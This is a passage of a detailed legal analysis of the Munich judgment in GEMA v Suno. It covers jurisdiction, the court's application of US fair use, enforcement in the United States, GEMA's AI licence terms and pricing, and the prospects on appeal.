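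As a fallback, GEMA relied on section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows lawsuits where a defendant has property. Suno argued that section 131 rules this out because the jurisdiction it grants is exclusive. The court did not need to decide the point.

### A route for collecting societies only

Reed Smith (2026) points out that publishers and record companies cannot use section 131. Universal could not rely on it to sue Suno in Munich over American training, even for a recording of one of GEMA's six songs.

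The court justified this privilege by the special position of collecting societies, which are subject to detailed regulation, and cited Lutzi's post in support. Lutzi had written that their position might justify the rule, and noted that German law obliges them to grant licences on appropriate terms. But he also called the resulting jurisdiction "clearly exorbitant", because it lets German societies bring foreign disputes to German courts.

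Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* calls the result surprising, because a court whose jurisdiction rests on a local infringement would normally rule only on that infringement. It attributes the rule to Germany's protective attitude toward authors and compares it with a French provision that helps film composers sue in France. The comparison supports a special rule for authors, but GEMA, which collects more than a billion euros a year, needs this protection less than a lone composer.

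*Throwing comity to the wind* (2026), a post on the American blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, was much more critical. Comity is the respect that courts of one country show for the laws and courts of another, and the post argues that countries normally leave conduct abroad to the courts there. It cites the EU's own brief in *Abitron v Hetronic*, an American trademark case. That case was about how far American law reaches abroad, whereas the Munich judges applied American law to conduct in America, though they decided for themselves how to interpret it.

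### American law in a German courtroom

Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, a court decides a copyright claim by the law of the country for which the plaintiff seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. The Munich court therefore applied American law to the training. German law still governed GEMA's contracts with the authors and the assessment of the evidence, so in its fair use analysis the court reused its finding that the model had memorised the songs.

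German judges have to find out what foreign law is, including how courts abroad apply it. Lutzi had thought the Munich court might first order expert evidence. Suno asked for an expert, but the judges refused and did the research themselves, partly in the library of Munich's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. Transnational Litigation Blog credits them with a solid understanding of American law but notes that people already disagree about the judges' assessment of fair use.

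The American claim covers the recordings Suno downloaded, the converted files and the backups. The court did not decide whether the model's parameters are also a copy under American law, because GEMA had not raised this. In the American claim, GEMA used the six outputs only as evidence, but they were decisive for three of the four factors.

### The four fair use factors

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Suno argued that its training was highly transformative because it used the songs for a new purpose, to extract information about style and structure. GEMA replied that the model produced copies of the songs and nothing completely new. The court accepted that training a music generator can be transformative, but found that the six outputs had the same purpose as the originals, because people listen to both. Suno's intentions did not matter, since in *Warhol v Goldsmith*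 (2023) the US Supreme Court looked at the objective purpose of a use. Suno's paid subscriptions also made the use commercial.

The judges added that Suno had not explained why it needed these six songs in particular. Hardly any developer could pass this test, because removing any one song from a dataset of millions barely makes it less useful.

The second factor is the nature of the work, and creative works get more protection than factual ones. GEMA called the songs highly creative. Suno pointed out that they had already been published and relied on the Google Books ruling, which allowed Google to scan whole books for its search service. The court answered that publication status matters mainly when a work is unpublished, and that Google's technology did not depend on the creative content of the books, whereas Suno's generator depends on the music.

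For the third factor, the amount used, Suno said its training required complete recordings. American courts have allowed companies to copy whole works if the copies stay hidden inside a technical process. Google Books, for example, showed at most three excerpts per search, each about an eighth of a page. The Munich court found that Suno's copies had not stayed hidden, because the songs reappeared in substantially similar form in the output. It again objected that Suno had explained why it needed complete recordings in general, but not why it needed these six.

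The fourth factor is the effect on the market, which GEMA defined as music for listening, including streaming, downloads, radio and television. It expressly left out the market for training licences, although it sells such licences itself, presumably because an American judge in *Kadrey v Meta* had not accepted the loss of that market as harm.

The party that claims fair use has to prove it, and the court found that Suno had not done so. Suno argued that GEMA had not proved that anyone listened to the outputs instead of the originals. GEMA submitted tutorials for making cover versions with Suno and a post by a Suno investor, who said she had moved most of her listening to Suno.

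The court also reasoned that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, so the effect would be considerable even if only one prompt in 4 or one in 176 produced a close copy. This overstates the evidence, because those rates come from prompts containing the complete lyrics of a hit. Nobody told the court how many visitors entered such lyrics, so the finding depends heavily on the burden of proof.

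### Why Bartz and Kadrey did not save Suno

The Anthropic and Meta rulings that Suno relied on came from federal judges in California in 2025, and both concerned books and language models. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but he stressed that the authors had not complained of infringing output. If they had, he wrote, they "would have a different case". He ruled separately that the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library were infringing. A court approved a settlement over those copies on 20 July 2026.

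The judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta, but he thought that training on protected works without permission would probably be unlawful in most cases, because AI could flood the market and leave authors with less reason to write. Meta won because the authors had not provided evidence of this harm. Even when prompted to reproduce the books, Meta's model had produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them.

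GEMA had outputs that closely resembled the works, which the plaintiffs in both cases lacked. This is a sound reason to distinguish the rulings, and a footnote in *Kadrey* strengthens it. The judge wrote that training is less transformative if the model is meant to produce works like those it learned from. Suno trained its model on songs to make songs, whereas a chatbot trained on novels can also write emails and computer code.

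However, these differences do not mean that GEMA would win. The *Bartz* judge assessed the training and the library separately, and another American judge could separate training from output in the same way. She might find that Suno was allowed to copy "Forever Young" for training but not to produce a near-copy for a user. GEMA would then lose its American claim, because that claim covers only the training.

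Suno made a similar argument in Munich, saying that infringing outputs were isolated cases at most and did not change the basic purpose of the training. The court replied that these outputs were serious and formed the core of the dispute. GEMA's best answer is that fair use depends on the particular works in the lawsuit, so Suno's treatment of millions of other songs does not matter.

The court's explanation of why Suno was responsible for the outputs under American law was weaker. It said that Suno was a direct infringer because it had made a "material contribution" to the outputs. American lawyers normally use that phrase for contributory infringement, where a company helps somebody else to infringe. This slip does not decide the case, because Suno undoubtedly made the training copies itself.

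An American judge is also asking about outputs. In the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her comments suggest that the Munich court was right to treat outputs as important, though they don't show how she will rule.

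### YouTube's rolling cipher under American law

American law prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a work. The Munich court rejected Suno's argument that YouTube's cipher controls only copying, citing three decisions in which American courts had treated the cipher as an access control. It added that an access control does not have to be impossible to bypass, and that a measure against copying can also control access.

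This counted heavily against Suno under the first fair use factor. The judges took a position between those of the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* judges. The *Bartz* judge doubted that pirated copies could ever be fair use if the company could have bought the books. The *Kadrey* judge did not think unlawful sources ruled out fair use and was unsure whether bad faith mattered much.

For this the Munich judges relied on *Harper & Row*, a 1985 Supreme Court ruling against a magazine that had quoted from a stolen manuscript. They called the Supreme Court's position clear, but it became less so in 2021, when the Court said in *Google v Oracle* that scepticism about the role of bad faith in fair use was justified. The judges cited that decision on other points but did not discuss this passage.

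They were also inconsistent about what Suno knew. In the fair use analysis, they left open whether Suno had broken the rule deliberately or misunderstood the law in good faith, but when they considered the injunction, they wrote that Suno had knowingly violated the same rule.

### An American injunction and a German right to information

An American court does not have to grant an injunction, or order to stop, every time it finds an infringement. Under *eBay v MercExchange*, a Supreme Court patent ruling that judges also apply to copyright, the plaintiff has to show that:

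- it has suffered irreparable harm,
- money would not be enough to make up for it,
- the balance of hardship between the parties favours an injunction, and
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Suno said that GEMA had not shown that any of the test's four conditions were met, and that a German court lacked the factual basis to apply the test. The judges answered that they also have to weigh fairness under German law, and found all four conditions met. They reasoned that nobody could undo the copying or predict how often the songs would appear in future outputs. They also reasoned that Suno could avoid the order by taking a licence, and that the public could use other music generators.

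The second condition was the hardest for GEMA to meet, because it sells licences and says it wants payment, which makes money look like an adequate remedy. The court replied that a licence also sets how long, where and how a company may use the music. That is true, but GEMA offers those terms to any AI company that pays.

Suno also argued that the claim was pointless because the training was over. But under American law, a defendant that stops voluntarily has to show that it will not start again, and Suno had not shown this. It could repeat the argument on appeal now that it is retiring its older models.

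GEMA also wanted to know how much Suno had copied and earned. Suno objected that American copyright law gives no independent right to this information, because the parties obtain it through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. German procedure has no equivalent, but German law does give a separate right to information. Combining American copyright law with German procedure would have left GEMA with neither discovery nor a right to information, although either system on its own would have given it one of them. The judges filled the gap with the German principle of good faith. This was sensible, because the gap was only an accident of combining the two systems, and GEMA can hardly calculate damages without the information.

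### The American lawsuits against Suno

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno in federal court in Massachusetts, while Warner has settled. Their first lawsuit, from June 2024, concerns about 560 recordings. The judge told them to bring further recordings in a parallel case, so on 18 September 2026 they filed a second lawsuit over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

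American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. If the record companies won that amount for every recording in the second lawsuit, Suno would owe about $9 billion, well above its June valuation of $5.4 billion. Courts rarely have reason to award the maximum for so many recordings, but Suno could still owe a large sum if its fair use defence fails.

Suno filed its answer on 20 October. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free download program. Suno pleaded fair use and copyright misuse, a defence against owners who abuse their rights.

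On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it had ruled on fair use in the first (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). Both sides in the first case were still waiting for summary judgment on fair use, meaning a ruling made without a trial, based on facts that the parties do not seriously dispute.

The record companies' cases concern recordings, while GEMA's concerns compositions. American copyright in a recording covers copies of the actual sounds but not a new recording that merely imitates them. A generated version of "Daddy Cool" could therefore infringe the composition without infringing the recording. In deciding whether the training was fair, the Massachusetts judge may give similar melodies less weight than the Munich court did. The lawsuit by Round Hill, a music publisher, is closer to GEMA's in this respect.

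The singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians have also started a proposed class action, in which they seek to sue Suno on behalf of a larger group. They accuse Suno of exploiting attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Because their complaint is about artists' identities, even a win might do little to settle whether Suno could train on a composition.

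### If an American court finds fair use

A ruling for Suno in Massachusetts would not overturn the Munich judgment. GEMA is not a party to the record companies' cases, and German judges do not have to follow an American court. Reed Smith notes that the Munich judgment has no direct legal effect in Massachusetts either.

An American ruling could still influence an appeal in Munich, because German judges must apply American law as American courts do. A decision by one federal trial judge would carry some weight, and one by an appeals court or the Supreme Court would carry much more.

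The reasons for such a ruling would matter as much as the result. If the judge found fair use because the record companies had shown no infringing output, GEMA could distinguish the case as the Munich court distinguished *Bartz*. But if she held that training was fair even when a model reproduced protected works, she would contradict the Munich court's main argument in its analysis of American law.

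GEMA could then lose the order against training in the United States, along with the related damages and information. It would keep the rulings in its favour on the model on German servers and the output in Germany, because these rest on German law.

### Enforcing the order in the United States

The judgment orders Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this extraterritorial effect. But the Munich court itself says that under international law, a state can enforce a judgment only on its own territory or with the other state's consent. German officials cannot inspect Suno's computers in Massachusetts or seize its American bank account. If Suno disobeys, GEMA can seek fines in Germany, but it would need an American court's help to enforce the order in the United States.

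GEMA would probably struggle to get an American court to enforce the injunction. Massachusetts's statute on recognising foreign judgments covers only sums of money, and it excludes fines and other penalties. An American judge could still recognise the injunction out of comity, but would have considerable discretion to refuse. The judge might also ask whether the Munich court should have had jurisdiction over the training.

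An American judge could also re-examine fair use. In 2007, a federal appeals court in New York considered a judgment that French fashion houses had won in France against an American website for publishing photographs of fashion shows. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether fair use would have protected the website. GEMA is in a somewhat better position than the fashion houses because the Munich judges have already applied the American rule, though this also makes it easy for an American judge to find that they applied it wrongly.

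Politics could make recognition even harder. Chat GPT Is Eating the World expected the ruling to attract the American government's interest, and Pinsent Masons reports that the government has viewed AI developers' use of other people's work favourably. American judges do not have to share that view, but they would be deciding whether to help a German society stop an American company from training AI in America.

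A damages award would have a better chance of being recognised in Massachusetts than the injunction. The Munich court has decided that Suno owes damages but has not yet set the amount. If GEMA later obtains a final judgment for a specific sum, it could ask a Massachusetts court to recognise it under the statute, although Suno could contest the German court's jurisdiction.

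## What GEMA's AI licences cost and who takes them

Under its licence for music generators, GEMA expects payment from any company that offers a generator in Germany, even if the company trained its model elsewhere, such as in Massachusetts. GEMA reasons that the songs remain in the model wherever it was trained, and that people in Germany use the model to make music.

### The terms of the two-part licence

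According to GEMA's *Two components*, the AI company pays 30 per cent of all net income from its model or system. This includes subscriptions and any other money it earns from output on its own platform. The fee covers the original training and later fine-tuning, whatever format of the songs the company used. If the company earns little or nothing, it still owes a minimum fee that depends on how much output the model produces.

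The other part of the licence covers the use of a song after it is generated. If a shop plays it as background music or a platform streams it, GEMA wants a further payment for its members, whose share must be at least as large as for music written entirely by people. In return, GEMA promises users that they can use the song without infringing copyright.

When GEMA presented the licence in *AI and music* (2024), it cited a Goldmedia forecast that generative AI in music would be worth over $3 billion by 2028. If every music generator in the world paid GEMA's rate of 30 per cent, they would pay about $900 million, less than the €950 million of royalties that Goldmedia considered at risk in Germany and France alone. The fees would not replace what GEMA fears its members will lose, which helps to explain why it also wants to charge for later use.

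In its AI Charter, GEMA (2024) also demands a share when a company trains on synthetic data, or AI-generated material. Without this rule, a company could train a new model on an old model's songs and say it had used no human music.

GEMA's English description of the licence does not define "net income" or give the amount of the minimum fee. A Goldmedia study of music streaming put the *Nettoeinnahmen*, or net income, from a standard €9.99 monthly subscription at €8.39. This is the price less 19 per cent value added tax (VAT), so the German word apparently means income after VAT but before the company's own costs. GEMA probably means something similar, because a share of profit would be easy to avoid for a fast-growing AI company that spends everything it earns on computing.

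### An example with Suno's prices

Suno has not agreed to these terms, so the following figures only illustrate how much depends on the definition of net income. They use Suno's $10 subscription, which allows 500 songs a month, and an invented profit of $2.

| What counts as net income | Amount | Fee at 30% | Fee per song if the subscriber makes all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full price | $10.00 | $3.00 | 0.6 cents |
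| The price without VAT, if it includes 19% | $8.40 | $2.52 | 0.5 cents |
| A profit of $2 after all costs | $2.00 | $0.60 | 0.12 cents |

Most subscribers probably make far fewer songs than they are allowed to. Someone who pays $10 and makes 50 songs would bring in 6 cents a song. The average across Suno would be about 3.5 cents, based on its $300 million in annual recurring revenue and Holzmüller's figure of 7 million songs a day.

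That average includes songs by free users. The minimum fee matters most for these songs because they bring in no revenue to take 30 per cent of. Without the fee, a company could give away millions of songs to attract users and owe songwriters nothing for them.

The total depends even more on which countries count:

fee = 30% × annual net income × share of that income from Germany

If all of Suno's $300 million income counted, it would owe $90 million a year. If only German income counted, and Germany provided 5 per cent of the total (an invented figure), Suno would owe $4.5 million. At 10 per cent, it would owe $9 million.

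GEMA does not expressly limit the fee to German income, but it can hardly intend to take a share of worldwide income, because if societies in four countries each demanded 30 per cent of that, Suno would owe them 120 per cent of its income.

A fee of $4.5 million is about 1 per cent of what Suno raised from investors in June, and it would increase GEMA's revenue by roughly 0.3 per cent. Neither side would have much reason to fight for years over that sum alone. But if Suno accepted the rate in Germany, songwriters elsewhere would probably ask for it too, and paying it everywhere would cost Suno $90 million a year.

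### Who has taken the licence

No company that sells a music generator is known to have taken the two-part licence, before or after the Suno ruling. The licence had not caught on by January 2025. In July 2026, when GEMA launched PLAI, its general counsel Kai Welp said he hoped a win against Suno would help with licensing generative services.

Welp said that GEMA and Suno discussed a settlement at the hearing in March, but that Suno had no interest in a licence and insisted it did not need one. He was speaking on *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, a podcast by ZEVEDI, a German centre for responsible digitalisation.

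Suno's refusal to take a licence is weak evidence that 30 per cent is too much, because a company that believes it owes nothing will refuse at any price. The refusal has been somewhat stronger evidence since Suno launched v6 in September, because Suno now pays some rights holders for music. The price may be why it still has no agreement with GEMA, or it may be that signing one would weaken its position in the dispute over whether it needed permission.

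### PLAI by GEMA

Klangio, a Karlsruhe company founded in 2018, is a customer for GEMA's other AI product, PLAI by GEMA. It uses PLAI to train its software, which turns recordings into sheet music. SZA Schilling, Zutt & Anschütz (2026), the law firm that advised Klangio, announced the licence agreement on 24 July, a week before the Suno judgment.

According to GEMA, PLAI contains about 57,000 works and 178,000 audio files in more than 60 genres. It combines selected works from GEMA's repertoire with production music, which composers write for films, television and advertising. Five partners supply the recordings and metadata: Bailer Music Publishing, Earmotion Audio Creation, Intervox Production Music, Music Sculptor and Sonoton Music. GEMA offers the dataset only to customers and can select files to suit each one. But according to Music Business Worldwide's *As GEMA awaits its Suno copyright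 verdict*, Klangio's version also has about 178,000 files, roughly as many as the full dataset.

PLAI customers get the rights to both the compositions and the recordings. They also get detailed metadata, including each piece's key, tempo, chords and instruments, and where its sections begin and end. For a company like Klangio, the metadata may be as useful as the rights. Software that transcribes chords has to learn from recordings with labelled chords, and Klangio would otherwise have to find or produce those labels itself.

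GEMA does not offer PLAI for music generators, whose output could compete with the songs in the dataset, though some commentary presents PLAI as a licensed alternative for companies like Suno. The dataset would also be small for a generator, since Suno trained on millions of recordings.

Klangio's purchase is good evidence that at least one developer will pay for convenient and legally safe training data. But Klangio, a transcription company, does not have to give up 30 per cent of its income under the two-part licence. It pays for PLAI instead, and GEMA has not announced the price. The purchase is therefore weak evidence of what a music generator would be willing to pay.

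### What other rights holders have agreed

Suno's competitors and some large music companies have made deals that don't use GEMA's licensing model. Schwarzkopp (2026) wrote in *Der KI-Round-up* on 3 December that the major music companies and some nearly as large now have licences with several AI companies. The prices are mostly secret, so it is easier to compare what the deals cover.

| Licence or deal | Announced | Known payment terms | Main use |
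|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA's two-part licence | September 2024 | 30% of net income, a minimum fee and payment for later use | Training, output and later use of generated music |
| STIM's AI licence | September 2025 | Licence fees and a share of revenue | Training and output, with technology to trace the works behind a song |
| Universal with Udio, Warner with Udio | Autumn 2025 | Not public | Settlement of lawsuits and licensed AI products |
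| Warner with Suno | November 2025 | Not public | Settlement of a lawsuit and licensed AI models |
| Universal with ElevenLabs | September 2026 | Not public | A platform where fans work with participating artists' music |

Music Business Worldwide reported that the deals with Suno and Udio settled lawsuits. Their prices would be hard to compare with GEMA's rate even if they were public, because a single price could cover past infringement, future use of recordings and an unrelated business. Warner's settlement, for example, included the sale of its concert platform, Songkick, to Suno.

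Welp (2026) said in *Lizenzierung für KI-Audionutzungen von Werken*, a presentation in Munich, that rights holders are paid under the American deals for training, generation of output and later use. GEMA charges for the same three stages but combines training and generation in the 30 per cent fee. Welp did not give the American rates, but the structure of those deals supports GEMA's claim that a single payment for training is not the normal commercial solution.

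The deals Welp described also use a "walled garden", which means users are not supposed to take generated songs off the platform. This leaves little later use to license, such as bars playing the songs. It also limits how far the songs can compete with human music. Under GEMA's licence, the songs can leave the platform, and whoever uses them elsewhere has to pay.

Universal's agreement with the audio company ElevenLabs is an example of a narrow licence. According to *ElevenLabs schließt erste Lizenzvereinbarung mit einem Majorlabel* (Nehrkorn, 2026), the first product will let fans make remixes, mashups and new versions of songs with participating artists. ElevenLabs will run it separately from its existing music generator. The company also works with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt. It is easier for an artist to stay out of such a platform than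 for a songwriter to stay out of a licence for GEMA's whole repertoire.

The Swedish society STIM is the closest comparison because it also licenses compositions collectively. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make AI covers of songs. STIM requires its licensees to use technology that estimates which works influenced an output, so it can pay their authors.

Welp told ZEVEDI that there is currently no technical method for measuring how often a model uses a particular work. GEMA would therefore distribute AI fees by general indicators, as it does with fees from bars, where nobody writes down every song. It already pays out some money in a way that favours less established songwriters, and Welp expects them to benefit from AI fees too, even if they cannot prove that a company trained on their songs.

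GEMA's method is cheaper to run and does not depend on technology that may produce wrong results. If that technology works, STIM's method would tie payment more closely to the songs a model relies on, which matters to a company that wants to know exactly what it is paying for.

### Whether 30 per cent is too much

Streaming is the most useful benchmark, because its customers also pay a monthly fee for music. In Goldmedia's study, the €8.39 of net income from a subscription divides as follows:

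| Recipient | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming service | €2.52 | 30% |
| Record companies and performers | €4.62 | 55% |
| Songwriters and music publishers | €1.26 | 15% |

GEMA therefore wants AI companies to pay twice the share that songwriters and publishers get from streaming. It argues that generative AI is the most intensive way to use music, and that the original authors' creative contribution is especially important to it. This argument has some merit, because a streaming service brings listeners to a song and pays each time they play it, whereas a generator can use the song to make a replacement.

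However, a streaming service delivers songs other people made, while Suno has to build and run a model that generates them. Most of its output does not resemble any particular work. A company like Suno could reasonably argue that it contributes more than Spotify does, and that songwriters should therefore receive a smaller share.

The record companies also want to be paid. In streaming, they and the performers get about €3.67 for every euro that goes to songwriters and publishers. At the same ratio, an AI company that paid GEMA 30 per cent of its income would owe them another 110 per cent. So either the songwriters would have to accept less than 30 per cent, or the record companies a much smaller share than they get from streaming.

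GEMA can make a good case that recordings should get a smaller share. People who stream "Daddy Cool" want to hear Boney M.'s recording, but a generator produces a new one. But Suno needed the original recordings for training, and it copied the singers' sound as well as the tunes. If record companies and songwriters each received 30 per cent, the AI company would keep 40 per cent, more than a streaming service keeps. GEMA's rate is high, but it may be workable unless the record companies demand much more.

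The price should also depend on how many of the training songs are in GEMA's repertoire. If a company trained half on GEMA's songs and half on music it had licensed elsewhere, it would pay for the same output twice if GEMA took the full 30 per cent. GEMA does not say in its description whether the rate would fall then. This matters for Suno's v6 because Suno already pays Warner, BMG and Believe.

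### Paying for songs that copy nothing

The fee for later use is harder to justify than the fee for the generator. If a hairdresser plays an AI song that resembles no existing work, GEMA wants her to pay at least as much as for a song written by a person, although she has not played anything its members wrote.

GEMA replies that generated music contains protectable elements of the training works, citing recent studies. It showed this for six songs in Munich, but not for AI music in general. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition thinks that models reproduce their training works in relatively few cases. He therefore believes that GEMA's win against OpenAI obscures the real problem.

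The hairdresser cannot easily tell which AI songs are safe, so GEMA's promise that she won't infringe has some value. Welp argues that licensed generators should become more attractive, because musicians who use an unlicensed one do not know whether its output infringes someone's rights. But protection against a small risk is normally worth a small premium, not the full price of a human song.

GEMA may be able to collect the fee anyway under the *GEMA-Vermutung*, or GEMA presumption. German courts presume that music is protected and that GEMA manages the rights in it, so someone who plays music in public and refuses to pay has to show otherwise. This spares GEMA from identifying every song played in every bar. Welp argues that the presumption should also apply to AI-generated music.

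The presumption makes sense if nearly all the music people play belongs to GEMA or one of its partner societies. But Welp also told ZEVEDI that radio stations increasingly play AI music at night and that, according to streaming services, a third of the songs uploaded each day are purely AI-generated. He added that uploads are not the same as listening. Still, the more AI music people play, the less reason courts have to presume that a song has a human author whom GEMA represents.

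Songs that combine human and AI work are a separate problem. Welp said in his presentation that GEMA members registered 3 million new works in 2025, and that GEMA deducts nothing for parts made with AI. He also concluded from a Munich local court ruling of 13 February 2026 that general prompts probably do not make the user an author, but more specific ones might.

If a songwriter writes the lyrics and Suno supplies the tune, GEMA may therefore treat her as the author of the whole song. The authors whose songs Suno trained on would then be paid only if GEMA reduced her share or charged the bar twice. In its description of the licence, GEMA does not say which it would do.

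Some reasons to pay songwriters for competition from AI do not depend on copying. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung*, an article on a basic payment for authors, argues that AI companies need a supply of new human work so that their output can reflect new events and forms of expression. If AI music drives songwriters out of the profession, future models will have less new music to train on. This argument supports a law that makes AI companies contribute, but it does not prove that a particular song infringes copyright.

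The German government has proposed such a law at EU level. AI providers would pay when their systems produce content that competes with human work, and collecting societies would distribute the money, according to *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). This would give GEMA a much firmer basis for charging for output. Proposing a new right also suggests that the government does not think existing copyright law already requires payment for every competing song.

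Under the government's proposal, only rights holders who make their works available for training free of charge would receive the new payment, while those who object could negotiate their own licences. GEMA's members might therefore have to choose between the payment and a training licence, but GEMA wants them to be paid for both training and output.

### What one society can license

A company that takes GEMA's two-part licence still needs permission to use the recordings and, by Welp's account of the American deals, the singers' voices. GEMA also can't promise an AI company the worldwide repertoire, because publishers may control the rights to many British and American songs.

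This is a serious drawback for a company that wants to settle everything at once, but it doesn't justify paying GEMA nothing. Radio stations and streaming services also need permission from several rights holders. GEMA and its partners in ICE could in principle license music to AI developers together, as they already do for online music services. PLAI avoids the problem by including only music for which its partners can supply the recordings.

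Welp has suggested extended collective licensing as a partial solution. Under this system, a collecting society can also license works by authors who have not joined it, though they can usually opt out. An AI company would have fewer people to find, and GEMA would not have to prove that it represents every song in a dataset. But authors who never joined GEMA would have to opt out to stop it from licensing their music.

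Drexl (2025) sees two other disadvantages in such licences. They benefit whoever holds the rights, who may be a publisher rather than the author, and they do not guarantee that a company has to pay in the country where it offers its service. One alternative he lists would let AI companies use works for development but require the companies to pay authors when distributing the finished system. This would ensure payment in the countries where people use the system, but Drexl doubts that it would properly compensate authors for the freedom to train on their works.

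### GEMA's duty to license and disputes over the price

Section 34 of the Collecting Societies Act requires GEMA to license the rights it manages to anyone who asks, including Suno, on reasonable terms. These terms must be objective and non-discriminatory, and they must provide appropriate remuneration for the rights holders. The duty exists because a society that controls so much music could otherwise decide which businesses may operate.

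If GEMA agrees terms with a new kind of online service, the Act does not automatically require it to offer them to another one. A service counts as new for its first three years on the European market. GEMA could therefore give an early licensee a discount without having to extend it to every later customer.

Under Section 39, a society's tariffs should normally depend on the financial benefit the user gets from the works, which supports GEMA's choice of a percentage of income. But GEMA also has to take account of how much the works contribute to the whole activity. Suno could use this rule to argue for a lower rate, because customers also pay for its software and computing, and because it trained on music outside GEMA's repertoire.

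A company that considers a tariff too high can take the dispute to an arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. The parties normally have to do this before a court can decide whether the tariff applies or is reasonable. The board proposes a settlement, which becomes binding unless one of them objects in time. If one does, the courts can examine the price.

Under section 37, the company has permission to use the music while it disputes the fee if it pays GEMA the part it accepts and either pays the rest under reservation or deposits it. If GEMA demanded $4.5 million from Suno, as in the example above, and Suno considered only $1.5 million reasonable, Suno could pay $1.5 million, deposit the other $3 million and use GEMA's rights while the board considers the rate.

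This weakens the objection that GEMA can force AI companies to accept any price. It also makes the 30 per cent an opening demand that someone can challenge. The result could affect damages as well as future licences, since a court can use a reasonable licence fee to measure damages. But Suno would first have to accept that it needs GEMA's permission, which it denied throughout the case.

GEMA's duty to license also means that a songwriter who wanted to keep her music out of every AI generator could not count on GEMA to refuse a company willing to pay. Welp told ZEVEDI that GEMA has no internal debate about whether to make its members' works available to AI companies, and that he knows of no members who want a ban.

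## Appeals, enforcement and damages

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court under number 6 U 3662/25 e, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending. No hearing date is public. OpenAI told the Munich Regional Court I that it expected a hearing in about 18 months, which would mean around May 2027.

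No published source confirms that Suno has appealed. CMS describes the judgment as not yet final as of July 2026. A party has one month to appeal after its lawyers receive the full written judgment. If Suno's lawyers received it in August, the deadline passed in September, so either Suno has appealed or the judgment is now final. An appeal is much more likely, because Suno publicly rejected the ruling and is fighting similar claims in several other countries.

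Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the orders against Suno in the weekend edition of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, at Suno's expense. It has six weeks to do so.

### How an appeal works

The Munich Higher Regional Court can re-examine every legal question, but it must accept the lower court's factual findings unless there are specific reasons to doubt them. It also usually excludes evidence that a party could have presented earlier.

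This matters for Suno because the finding that its model contains the six songs is largely factual. Suno would have to show that the judges made a mistake in reaching it, most obviously by refusing to appoint an expert. The appeal court could appoint one itself, but the expert might confirm that the model contains the songs.

The next stage is the Federal Court of Justice, which considers only questions of law. The losing party needs permission to appeal there, but would probably get it in cases as novel as these. The court reviews whether a lower court researched foreign law properly, but not how it interpreted that law. The Munich Higher Regional Court would therefore probably be the last German court to decide whether Suno's training was fair use under US law.

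Either court can refer questions about EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, and a court of last instance normally has to if the answer is unclear and the case depends on it. GEMA asked for a referral in June 2025, before it had won either case, and Suno asked for one in November 2025, two weeks after OpenAI lost. LG München I refused both requests, mainly because it thought the EU court had already explained the relevant rights often enough.

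In the OpenAI case, the German court also expected the EU court to deal with AI training in *Like Company v Google*. The Advocate General has since recommended leaving the training questions in that case unanswered, so a higher German court has more reason to refer its own questions to the EU court.

### The findings most exposed on appeal

- A model counts as a copy of a song if simple prompts can make it produce the song, a view that has some support among German legal scholars, as Förster (2026) notes, but that others reject.
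- Suno's model contains the six songs, although no court-appointed expert examined it.
- The text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works as long as developers cannot prevent memorisation.
- A Munich court may judge copying in the United States because a collecting society is also suing the same company over infringements in Germany.
- Suno's training was not fair use, because its model produced near-copies of the songs.
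- Suno, and not the person who types the prompt, is responsible for the output.

Under German law, whoever technically produces a copy is responsible for it. LG München I held that a user who enters a simple, open-ended prompt only triggers the copying, while Suno controls the result because it chose the training data, designed the model and is responsible for what the model memorised. The court said this could change if a user provoked an output, for example by repeatedly rewording a prompt to steer the model. GEMA had entered the same prompt up to 176 times, but the court did not consider this steering because GEMA had not changed the wording.

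Suno compared its generator to an online radio recorder, for which the law treats the user as the one making the copy. It also claimed the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosting services, which store users' content. The court answered that a model is not a recording device and that the outputs are Suno's own content.

These answers are convincing for the melody, which no user supplied, but weaker for the decision to make a version of "Forever Young", because the user made that decision by entering the song's title and complete lyrics. An appeal court could hold the user more responsible and still accept that the model contains the song.

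Suno could also dispute that it communicates the songs to the public, since only someone with the direct link can hear an unpublished output. The court considered it enough that anyone can register and get the songs from the model. In the earlier OpenAI case, it found that OpenAI had infringed the right of making works available on demand, a specific form of communication to the public. It rejected that claim against Suno and relied on the general right in section 15(2) instead. GEMA won both times, but a higher court may want to settle which right applies.

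### What GEMA can enforce during an appeal

GEMA can enforce the orders before the judgment is final if it provides security, such as a bank guarantee, in case the other side later wins.

| Order | Security in the Suno case | Security in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | €150,000 for each of four | €200,000 for each of two |
| Disclosure | €70,000, including the ruling that Suno owes damages | €40,000 |
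| Total | €670,000 | €440,000 |

A court can fine the company up to €250,000 for each violation of a prohibition, but only for violations committed after GEMA has provided security for it.

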